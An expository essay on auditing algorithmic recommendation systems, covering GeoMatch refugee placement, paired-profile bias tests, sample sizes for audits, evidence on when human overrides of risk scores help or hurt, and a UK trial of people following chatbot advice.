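Auditors of software that recommends regions for refugees would have to examine its placements. They could change only the country of origin in a refugee's file and see whether the recommended region changes. They could also calculate, for each group, how much better its predicted chances are in the recommended regions than in an average region. This calculation would test the researchers' broader claim that refugees with weak prospects end up where earlier refugees struggled, because the software reserves places in better regions for people who would gain more from them. Someone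 with poor chances everywhere may still gain more than others from a good region, so the design alone does not determine who loses.

The developers published one relevant calculation, a footnote projecting that GeoMatch would save €5.3 million a year in benefits and extra tax revenue. Without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity, it would save €4.5 million, or 85% as much. Alajak and colleagues take the difference as proof that ethnic profiling is central to the tool's business strategy, but it looks more like a reason to drop those predictors. According to the Algorithm Register, COA uses data on ethnicity and religion only to check for bias, not to develop the algorithm. Country of origin and mother tongue are still among the inputs, so the footnote would be more useful if it also gave the savings without them.

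In *The First Location Is a Stumbling Block or a Stepping Stone* (Rice, 2025), GeoMatch's director, Michael Hotard, says his team always tests the tool's predicted impact on subgroups, including people of different genders and nationalities. Publishing those results for the Netherlands would address more of the criticism than the plots can.

### Who can contest a placement

Before GeoMatch was introduced, a COA employee interviewed each refugee about work, close family, medical needs and other ties to a region, and then drafted a recommendation. Employees still interview refugees, but they now receive three regions from GeoMatch before they write their own recommendation, and they can add up to three more. A separate decision-maker picks the final region from the combined list.

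COA and the developers agreed not to show employees the importance plots, arguing that too much focus on individual predictions would give an incomplete picture of the agency's goals. Alajak and colleagues object that employees therefore cannot challenge the software's reasoning or explain it to a refugee. The objection is fair, but the plots would help little because they describe a region's whole model, not one family's result. The family's predicted chances in several regions and the reason for any second-best recommendation would be more useful to an officer.

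Refugees have even less influence. COA's work instructions contain no clear guidance on explaining the software to them. On its website, COA briefly says that a computer system estimates their chances of work in different regions, but it gives little detail and does not explain whether they can opt out. Refugees have no direct part in the final choice. Even if an employee supports a refugee's request to live near relatives, the decision-maker can reject it.

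COA describes a larger role for human judgment. According to its entry in the register, an employee reviews the advice, considers where the refugee has a social network and would like to live, and decides on the region. If the employee departs from the advice, COA records the reason and can use it to improve the algorithm. Hotard also told Rice that a human always makes the final choice.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because staff can set GeoMatch's advice aside, while the refugee has no clear way to challenge either the advice or the official's choice. In Utrecht University's summary, the researchers say that human-in-the-loop oversight is "eliminated altogether", which is an overstatement because people add options and make the decision. Alajak and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on official documents and did not speak to refugees or case workers, so they can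 describe the procedure but not how people behave under it, including how often staff use their power to depart from the advice.

The developers' *Factsheet GeoMatch 2023* (Immigration Policy Lab, 2023) presents the tool's open-source code as evidence of a commitment to transparency. Anyone can use the code to study the method. But a particular family's recommendation also depends on COA's confidential records, the models trained on them and the number of places left that week, so nobody outside the agency could use the code to check that recommendation.

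### Testing with paired profiles

An auditor with no documents can still create two user profiles that differ in one trait and compare what each receives. Researchers developed this method to study people. In the Netherlands, they send rental agents replies from fictitious home-seekers and count how many are invited to a viewing. Rijksoverheid's *Meer bewustzijn over woondiscriminatie, maar nog geen gelijke kansen voor iedereen* (2026) reports a net discrimination rate of 14% against men with Moroccan-sounding names and 16% against women. The previous round had found no discrimination against any of the groups it tested. In a separate test, actors posing as landlords asked agents to exclude certain groups, and 78.5% of the agents were open to it to some degree. Software often replaces a process that has its own biases, so an audit should measure the biases of both if it can.

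In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) applied the method to China's four largest job boards. They created pairs of profiles that were identical except for gender and recorded the jobs each board recommended. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less than those recommended to men, required 0.9% less experience and came from smaller firms. Their advertisements also contained slightly more stereotypically female content, such as requests for patience, carefulness and beauty.

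The size of the gap depends on which jobs the auditor counts. In the version above, the difference in stereotyped content was 0.07 standard deviations. An earlier version of Zhang and Kuhn's paper reported 0.58 because it counted only the jobs that one profile in a pair saw and the other did not. The two figures would be consistent if about 12% of jobs differed between the lists, since 12% of 0.58 is 0.07. The smaller figure covers a woman's whole list, while the larger covers only the jobs that change when she states her gender. A report should give both, because an agency that wanted to look good would quote the smaller figure and its critics would quote the larger.

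Zhang and Kuhn found that the main cause was content-based matching between the text of the advertisements and the gender that new users declared in their CVs. Users' clicks and recruiters' reactions to those users contributed relatively little. This suggests a simple adjustment, which is to stop the matching software from reading the gender field. The finding may apply less to people who have used a job board for years, because the study's fictitious profiles gave the software little history to learn from.

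Paired profiles are good at isolating one trait, but they miss unfairness that works through other traits. Suppose a job board ranks people lower if they have a two-year gap in their CV. A man and a woman with identical gaps will get identical lists, so the audit will find nothing, even though far more women than men have taken time off to raise children. Zhang and Kuhn also compare people within the same occupation, so they don't test whether a board steers men and women into different occupations. Finally, the method tests whether the recommendations are equal, not whether anyone would benefit from following them, so two equally bad lists would pass.

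The auditor also has to test how the platform chooses who sees each job advertisement, because checking only the employer's settings would miss any bias the platform introduces. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes evidence that platforms such as Facebook, Google and LinkedIn can show advertisements unevenly by gender or race because of their own hidden optimisation, even when the advertiser has not asked for it.

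Chatbots suit the method because an auditor can send the same question thousands of times and change one detail. For example, the auditor could ask what salary an analyst with six years' experience should request, describing the analyst as a woman in one version and a man in the other. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one pair of answers isn't enough to show that the detail mattered. If its suggestions typically varied by $8,000 either way (one standard deviation), the auditor would need about 1,000 answers to each version to have a good chance of detecting an average difference of $1,000. Collecting that many answers is still much easier than waiting for real outcomes.

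Making the test realistic is harder. Few users announce their gender this way. The chatbot is more likely to infer it from an earlier conversation or a mention of a husband, and it may respond differently to those cues. An auditor also has to decide which differences are wrong. A chatbot should probably suggest the same salary to both analysts, but it should not give the same list of affordable colleges to a pupil whose family earns $30,000 and one whose family earns $300,000. The findings also apply to only one version of the model, which the company may replace within months.

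### How many outcomes an audit needs

An auditor has to compare the system's predictions with what happened to establish whether people benefited, which documents and test profiles cannot show. The comparison requires the original predictions, the option each person took, and the outcome. If 1,000 people each had a predicted 40% chance of finding work and only 300 found it, the predictions were too optimistic.

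The comparison needs to cover each group separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, did this for a Dutch model that selected welfare applicants for investigation. The reporters obtained tables of correct and incorrect predictions by age, gender, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood. The tables counted a prediction as correct if it matched caseworkers' judgment of whether the application was worth investigating. If the caseworkers were biased against a group, a model that shared their bias would look accurate. Employment records avoid this problem because whether somebody worked doesn't depend on an official's opinion of them.

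Small groups limit auditors just as they limit the software. Suppose 30% of people in one group find work after following the recommendations, and 25% in another. The number of people an auditor needs in each group to detect the difference is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the groups do not differ. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With rates of 25% and 30%, the result is about 1,250 people per group.

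| Success rates | Gap | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 27.5% | 2.5 points | 4,860 |
| 25% and 30% | 5 points | 1,250 |
| 25% and 35% | 10 points | 330 |
| 25% and 40% | 15 points | 150 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Few services have 1,250 recent cases from one country of origin, let alone in one region. With 200 people per group, an audit would detect a five-point gap only about one time in five. A finding of "no significant difference" between such groups therefore establishes very little, and auditors should publish the range of gaps that their data cannot rule out. Enlarging the comparison group helps only to a limited extent, because even with unlimited data on everyone else, an auditor would need nearly 600 people from the small group to detect a five-point gap.

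Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and all the groups fare equally well. A stricter threshold that keeps the overall risk at 5% raises the number of people needed in each group from 1,250 to about 2,400. Naming a few groups in advance, as Meßmer and Degeling's scenarios would require, is usually better than searching through all of them afterwards.

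In *Location matching on shaky grounds*, Strasser Ceballos and Kern simulated GeoMatch with German survey data and found that the gains in integration differed substantially depending on which outcome the system targeted. An auditor who checks only that outcome may miss losses in others, such as how long jobs last.

Even perfectly accurate predictions do not show that the recommendations help, since people might have done better in a region the software underrates. Backtests only partly address this problem, and secondhand accounts can exaggerate their results. Rice reports that the recommendations made refugees twice as likely to find a job, well above the developers' own figures.

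A randomized trial would provide the missing comparison, as one did in Switzerland. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* describes plans for a trial with COA, and *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch* (Schot, 2025), a request for documents, refers to the Dutch pilot as based on a randomized study with a control group. By the formula, a trial would need about 1,180 people in each group to detect COA's target of a rise from 12% to 16%. If officials followed only half of the recommendations, the average gain might shrink to two percentage points, and the trial would need about 4,400 people in each group. Both numbers are too low because family members are placed together and their outcomes are correlated.

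### Watching the system after launch

COA plans to check GeoMatch every month. According to the register, staff look at the quality and speed of the recommendations, the share that employees follow, and unintended effects such as discrimination. They update the algorithm when Statistics Netherlands publishes new employment data. These checks require continuous access to the system's records, which generally only the agency and its contractors have.

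Monthly monitoring is good at catching sudden faults. If a software update misread the education field and treated everyone as having no schooling, the mix of recommended regions would probably shift within days. If employees stopped following the advice for one region, they might have learned that a large employer there had closed. Staff can investigate either change long before employment results arrive.

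An audit is poor at detecting whether people are better off, because complete results take a year to arrive. A monthly check on discrimination therefore has to rely on predicted chances, and if the predictions are wrong for a group, the check will be wrong too.

The monthly samples are also small. COA expects GeoMatch eventually to help place over 35,000 refugees a year, or about 83 per region per month on average. A group that makes up a tenth of arrivals would have about eight people a month in a typical region. If staff tested all 35 regions each month at the 5% level, they could expect one or two false alarms every month, and would probably learn to ignore them. Combining several months of data before testing would delay the detection of a real problem. A sensible compromise is to check for large changes monthly and for differences between groups once a year.

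Outsiders depend on what an agency chooses to release. COA disclosed its monitoring report from April 2025 but withheld those from January, February and March. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes how Sweden's social insurance agency refused reporters' request for recent fairness evaluations of a model it used to select benefit claimants for investigation, although its supervisory authority had already published earlier results. The agency also declined to explain how figures on traits that people cannot change would help anyone evade investigation.

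## When professionals override a recommendation

A caseworker who spots a bad recommendation can reject it the same day, whereas an audit may need years of results to show that a system places people badly. Agencies and courts rely heavily on this power to reject recommendations. Placement officers using GeoMatch may accept, modify or disregard any recommendation, according to Stanford's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges can decide how much weight to give them.

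Overriding recommendations improves decisions only if the options people choose instead do better, on average, than the ones they reject. A reviewer can be good at spotting errors and still choose alternatives that do no better on average.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 60 of them, and 30 of those were wrong. A random 60 would include about six wrong ones, so she spots errors five times better than chance. But she has also rejected 30 sound recommendations. If overriding a wrong recommendation always fixes the decision and overriding a sound one always spoils it, 100 people still end up with a bad decision: 70 whose wrong recommendations she let stand and 30 whose sound ones she overrode.

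The result changes if some hits repair nothing or some misses do no harm. Let *h* be the share of overrides that hit a wrong recommendation, *r* the share of those hits where the replacement is right, and *s* the share of misses where the replacement is wrong. Overrides reduce the number of bad decisions if

*h* > *s*/(*r* + *s*)

The table applies this to three invented kinds of decision.

| Kind of decision | Hits that repair a case (*r*) | Misses that spoil one (*s*) | Share of overrides that must hit an error |
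|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, one of them right | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Many options, few of them good | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| Many options, most of them good | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Half of the recommendations the reviewer overrides in the example are wrong, so when there are only two options she corrects as many cases as she spoils. In the second row she corrects nine cases and spoils 27, because after rightly rejecting one town she still has to find a better one. In the third row she does a lot of good, since most of her mistakes send people somewhere just as suitable.

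One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. If failing to visit a child in danger is five times as bad as visiting a family unnecessarily, a child-protection worker who adds families to the visiting list does more good than harm as long as more than one in six of those families needed the visit.

Few agencies can calculate any of this, because their records don't include what would have happened if staff had followed the recommendations they rejected. The best evidence comes from places where a comparison arose by chance, through a lottery, the near-random assignment of judges to cases, or a software fault.

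### The Swiss refugee trial

The lottery took place in Switzerland, where the State Secretariat for Migration tested GeoMatch from January 2020 to June 2023. The trial covered only refugees whom officials could send to any canton, so it excluded people with close family in one place or medical needs that only some cantons could meet. The main analysis used 2,000 cases, each a single person or a family, with 2,156 adults in total. Their average age at arrival was 28, 16% were women, and more than half came from Afghanistan.

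When an officer entered a case, the computer randomly selected one of two kinds of recommendation. In half of the cases, it recommended the canton that GeoMatch had chosen to raise employment, and in the other half, it recommended a canton drawn at random from the available places, which resembled the normal procedure. The screen looked the same either way, and neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had received.

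The researchers also had to prevent GeoMatch from taking places in the best cantons away from the control group. They gave each group its own identical set of places, divided by canton and by group of origin, so about the same share of each group went to a given canton, such as Zurich or Uri. Any difference in employment therefore had to come from which people went where. However, GeoMatch could work with only half of the cases and half of the places, which probably reduced its benefit.

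The software had little data on the people it was placing. Its predictions used sex, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. The government's register did not record schooling, occupation, work experience or knowledge of the local language.

According to *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch's recommendations raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 24 days of work per adult over the three years.

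| Year of placement | Cases | Months employed, control group | Gain in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2,000 | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| 2021–2023 | 1,709 | 22.0% | 2.7 | 0.39 to 5.03 |
| 2022–2023 | 1,212 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.11 to 6.68 |

The interval for the whole trial barely excludes zero. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within families, the gain was 1.95 points and the interval ran from −0.10 to 4.01. The software probably helped, but the benefit could have been tiny or fairly large.

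The gain seems to have come mainly from longer jobs. The share of cases in which someone held one job for at least six months rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 40.2%. The share in which someone had worked at all rose by only 2.3 points, from 60.9%, and that increase could be due to chance. The six-month result deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers had not included that measure in their analysis plan.

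Even a small gain can justify a cheap tool. The researchers assumed the tool would cost 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and estimated that the government would save about 1,300 francs after those costs. Their estimate excludes the cost of developing the software.

### What the pandemic did to the predictions

The trial began just before COVID-19 reached Switzerland, and GeoMatch's training data came from people who had looked for work before the pandemic. In March 2020 the government closed shops, restaurants and leisure venues. Many refugees find their first jobs in restaurants and hotels, so GeoMatch could rate a canton highly because earlier arrivals had found such jobs there, just as those jobs were disappearing. A change that makes past data a poor guide to present cases is called distribution shift.

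Quarterly retraining could not fix the problem in time because results took three years. People who arrived in 2020 spent 99% of their first year under pandemic disruption, compared with 56% for those who arrived in 2021 and almost none for later arrivals.

Among people placed in 2020 and 2021, those in the cantons the software ranked highest for them did about as well as those in cantons it ranked somewhat lower. Among later arrivals, those in better-ranked cantons had higher employment. The gain for 2022 and 2023 was 3.9 points, also close to the 3.0 the software had predicted for the placements it made.

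The pandemic is therefore a plausible reason for the weak early results. The researchers' plan warned that the pandemic might harm the predictions, but it did not include a comparison of placement years. They registered the plan in March 2023, three years after the trial began but before they received any employment results. The gain was 4.6 points larger in the later period than in the earlier one. If the true gains had been equal, chance would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time with adjustment for people's characteristics, and 7% without. An agency planning to adopt GeoMatch should not treat 3.9 points as the normal effect.

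### Officers who accepted almost everything

Placement officers followed 96.5% of the recommendations that GeoMatch had optimised and 97.3% of those in the control group, overriding about 35 and 27 recommendations respectively. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The control group also tests whether overrides work as a safeguard. If a fault had made GeoMatch ignore its own predictions and recommend any canton with a free place, officers would have seen roughly what the control officers saw. The control officers accepted nearly all of their recommendations, and refugees' employment was about two percentage points lower than it could have been if GeoMatch had used its predictions. Human review gave refugees no detectable protection against a poor job match.

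Officers did not override GeoMatch more often in 2020 and 2021, when its rankings were least useful. The published figures imply that they followed about 98% of its recommendations in those years and 95.6% in the next two.

This does not mean the officers neglected their work. They did not know which recommendations came from employment predictions, and the results that might have shown them a problem were years away. Swiss placement officers work from records and do not meet applicants. The normal procedure distributes people across cantons by population and nationality, ignores job prospects, and considers refugees' wishes only in narrow legal exceptions. An officer who saw a Turkish couple assigned to Uri could not tell whether they would find work sooner in Geneva, and nobody had asked her to consider it.

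Officers could recognise some mistakes in the recommendations. When they overrode one, they wrote down why, and many of their reasons concerned family ties, rules on family reunification, or medical needs that required a particular canton. Officials had already removed most people with such needs from the trial, so the officers may have checked every case carefully for them and still accepted 97% of the recommendations. The trial had too few overrides to establish whether the families involved did better in the canton the officer chose.

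The rate at which officers follow recommendations means little unless we know what they were able to judge. Dutch officers interview refugees before writing their own advice, so they have more information to base a judgment on.

### Caseworkers who hardly looked

Another Swiss experiment produced the opposite behaviour. In 2005, the government gave some caseworkers in its employment offices a system that suggested which programme each job seeker should join, such as a language course, computer training or subsidised work (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*). For each type of programme, the system predicted how many of the next 12 months the person would spend in a job that lasted at least three months. It marked the best options in green and the worst in red, and updated the predictions every two weeks.

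The researchers drew lots in each office to decide which caseworkers would have access to the predictions. The 146 selected could look up predictions for their own clients but did not have to use them, while the other 137 had no access. The system also calculated predictions for the second group's clients without showing them to anyone, so the researchers could measure how often caseworkers would choose the recommended programme without knowing what it was.

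Caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37% of their clients, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. Those in Geneva ignored the system almost completely. Elsewhere, the programme the caseworker chose matched the top recommendation for 12% of job seekers, both in the group with access and in the group without it. When the researchers counted any programme that the system rated among the best, the match rate was 29% in both groups. The researchers found no clear increase in matches even for clients whose predictions the caseworker had opened.

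The system recommended a very different mix of programmes from the one the caseworkers used, so they had not simply reached the same conclusions on their own. Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or feared that the tool would later become compulsory. Canadian staff feared that a similar system threatened their jobs, and the government deleted its database in 2002 without ever trying the system in the field.

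The caseworkers may also have disagreed with recommendations because their goals differed from the system's. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-qualified clients was to improve the client's personal situation, while 35% named lasting employment and 25% a quick return to work, which was the law's priority. In one example, the system predicted 6.7 months of stable work for a job seeker if he entered no programme for now, and 2.7 months if he took a job-search or personality course. A caseworker who thought that losing his job had badly shaken the man might choose the course even while accepting the prediction as accurate. Counting overrides will not settle such a disagreement about the objective, but managers can settle it by changing what the system aims for or by telling caseworkers to follow the law's priority.

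It is unclear whether anyone missed out on a job because caseworkers ignored the system. So few choices changed that the experiment could not measure whether the system's choices were better. Earlier Swiss research had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than a lottery would have. They had little opportunity to improve, because they usually did not see how a client's new job turned out once the client left the register.

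The two Swiss cases differ most in what happened if the official did nothing. The refugee tool recommended a canton, which the officer could accept or replace. The caseworkers had to log in to see a prediction, and could otherwise run their meetings as before. A recommendation can also reduce the blame officials face for a mistake. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in which some judges' decisions came with a recommendation and others did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests this is because judges are blamed less for a mistake that follows an algorithm's recommendation.

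### When overrides are scarce

The number of overrides also depends on what a caseworker can offer instead. In St. Louis, caseworkers assign homeless households to emergency shelters or to transitional housing, which is more stable but scarce. A caseworker who gives a household a place in transitional housing against the usual rule has one fewer to give next week. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models such overrides as a limited budget.

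In the simplest version, a caseworker has two weeks and one override left. She should use it this week if the benefit is at least as large as the benefit she can expect next week. Suppose the benefit each week, on some scale of welfare, is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The average is 5, so she should override this week only if she sees a 6, which happens half the time. In another office, the benefit is 1 nine times out of ten and 41 the rest of the time. The average is still 5, but she should override this week only one time in ten. Doubling every benefit would change neither rate. When large benefits are rare, a good caseworker will override less often and wait for an exceptional case.

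The St. Louis records fit the idea that scarcity matters. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a type of accommodation when departures had freed places in it, and fewer when places were short. Exceptions were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers had to infer the usual rule from past assignments, so some of these "overrides" may be decisions that their reconstructed rule failed to capture.

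An agency could easily misread its override rate, since a fall might mean either that the recommendations have improved or that the housing is full.

### Judges who did worse than the score

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from American bail courts and child-protection services, where professionals make decisions about people rather than for them. A caseworker who overrides a recommended job or course is supposed to serve the client, who can say whether the replacement suits her. A judge deciding bail must protect the court and the public, while the defendant nearly always wants to go free. The studies are useful evidence of whether professionals can recognise a system's mistakes, but they do not settle whose interests an employment service should put first.

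*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

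A judge may depart from the recommendations simply because she prefers to release more people, which is not evidence of her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with a rule that released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. With the number of releases fixed, her overrides are useful only if the defendants she releases but the rule would jail are less likely to miss court or be rearrested than those she jails but the rule would release.

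Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers relied on the court's near-random assignment of judges to cases within the same shift. Some judges released almost everybody below a given score, so their cases indicate how such people behave when free. The researchers estimated the missing rate by extending the trend across all 62 judges to the point where every defendant below that score goes free. For the roughly 80% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%.

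On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct among released defendants than the score-based rule would have. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the rule, and 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The 69% estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points.

The study also estimates that misconduct would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% among those they did release. The judges would then have been jailing people who were less risky than average, though the gap is barely larger than the standard error. (Releasing everyone would still have meant more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.)

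The remaining 10% of judges beat the score. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. To find out why they did better, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information behind the risk score. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so they must have been adding something useful from the rest of the report. The other judges did worse than their model, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

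Some of the noise has identifiable sources. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money. Years of experience made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

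Judges who performed better in one half of the period tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, even with hundreds of cases each, which makes it hard to restrict overrides to them. An employment office with a few dozen overrides per caseworker would have far less data.

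The 90% figure also does not apply to all judges. In the first randomized trial of risk scores in American courts, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received the scores followed the recommendations about 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that access to the scores made no significant difference to the judges' errors. In the same trial, the algorithm alone misclassified more defendants than judges did without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, concluded that the algorithm's recommendations may be harsher than necessary, so a judge who rejected a harsh one could well have been right. Whether overrides help depends on the system's quality as well as the person's skill.

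Hiring is a closer parallel to the clerk's case, although a hiring manager serves the employer. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a system's advice made worse hires.

### Who benefits from the exceptions

Overrides can change who gets good decisions even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool was part of a bail reform, but racial gaps in release widened and total releases did not rise.

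In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges often departed from its recommendations, which prevented some of that harm but also some of the tool's benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that these departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants. An agency that reviews its overrides should therefore compare them between groups as well as count them.

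### Screeners with a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in a tool used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's screeners decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a family. In August 2016, the county gave them the tool, which scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was at the highest level, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

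The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation left out parts of some families' histories. Most scores were still close to what they should have been, but some were badly wrong. These errors let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compare the score screeners saw with the score they should have seen. The study covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

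The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of families both before and after it was introduced, but among families whose correct score put them at the highest level, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also noticed many scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. When a family's score should have been at the highest level, screeners were about as likely to investigate whether the displayed score was high or much lower.

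A later stage of the process supports their judgment. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. These decisions are a useful check, though the social workers may have relied on some of the same family records.

Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as those with correct ones. When the tool wrongly labelled a family as one that screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate, they still investigated 57% of the time. The rate for all families with that label was 66%, so they were somewhat more sceptical when the label was wrong.

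The nature of the fault probably explains part of this pattern. The score was missing events that were still in the county's records, so a screener who opened the file could see a previous investigation that the software had counted as zero. The caller might also have mentioned something worrying. The Swiss placement officers had no comparable second source on job prospects. The American judges had extra information, but most of them used it badly.

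De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the screeners mainly against the corrected score, so their study is evidence that people can detect a faulty calculation when they have the original facts. It does not show that screeners could have outperformed the tool when it was working properly. Because the fault was an accident rather than an experiment, it is also hard to say what helped the screeners most.

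Experience was likely one factor, since the screeners had learned to read the files and make decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score on the screen, would have caught the same errors.

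## When people decide alone on a system's advice

The hotline screeners in Allegheny County could open a family's file when a score looked wrong. A job seeker reading a list of vacancies at home has no similar file to check or colleague to ask. She judges the advice alone and bears the consequences of acting on it. Anthropic found that 22% of people in its sample of chatbot guidance conversations mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional. Others may have had help that they didn't mention, but some said they were using the chatbot because they could not reach or afford a professional, so they might otherwise have had no advice.

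### What she knows and what she can't see

A jobseeker knows things about her life that no database holds. For example, her neighbour may drive past the depot with the vacancy every morning, her mother may be getting frailer, or she may have left her last job because of the noise. Some of these facts decide whether a vacancy suits her, and a caseworker would have to ask to learn them.

People who know their own circumstances can still misjudge their chances. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, analysed an October 2023 survey in which French job seekers estimated their chance of finding work within three months. They used an algorithm to divide people into "optimists" and "pessimists". In the control group, the optimists put their chance at 59% on average, and 31% of them found work. The pessimists, about a third of the sample, put theirs at 15.8%,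 and 18.8% found work. Someone who thinks her chances are nearly twice as good as they are could easily dismiss sensible advice to look more widely.

She also cannot measure how often the system is wrong. Suppose half of all chatbots give sound career advice 90% of the time and the other half 60%. If she follows one piece of advice and it turns out well, the chance that she has one of the better chatbots rises from 50% to 60%. Ten good results in a row would raise it to 98%, but hardly anyone changes jobs ten times on a chatbot's advice. She cannot see the vacancies the system left out, or what its provider gains if she takes one option rather than another.

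A person who decides alone on a system's advice may follow bad advice or reject good advice. If she asks the system for advice often enough, she may lose the habit of judging for herself, and the provider may steer her towards something that suits the provider better than it suits her.

### How many people act on what a chatbot tells them

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people, a sample designed to be representative of the UK. Each person chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships, then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine versions of the conversation. In eight, people discussed their own problem, and the versions covered every combination of minimal or detailed instructions on safe practice, general or actionable advice,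 and whether the chatbot had the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and said whether they had followed the advice.

Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had not asked for help with anything. The hobby chatbot also gave tips, and some people no doubt used them, but 59.5% is high enough to suggest that some participants readily say yes to this sort of question. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6%.

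Of the three settings, only personal information clearly changed how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The chatbot had only a few questionnaire answers about each person. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a commercial chatbot may draw on dozens or hundreds of earlier conversations, so the effect could be larger outside the trial.

People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow the advice. Those who called their problem very severe were the least likely, but 62% of them still did. Automated graders also rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommended action was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no clear difference from low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that users fail to adjust their reliance to the stakes. That would be a fault if the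 advice got worse as the stakes rose, but they found no evidence that harmful advice was more common at higher stakes. Most participants brought fairly minor problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions as large as emigrating or having surgery.

With help from clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, the researchers trained a second model to detect harmful messages, which the system replaced before participants read them. A manual review found potential harm in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (just under 1%) would have received at least one such message. At that rate, about 9,600 people would receive one in a million similar unfiltered conversations.

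The filter was ethically necessary, but it removed the messages that would have tested the participants' oversight. The trial is good evidence that people readily act on advice that is nearly always acceptable, but it does not show whether they would have caught the messages that the filter removed.

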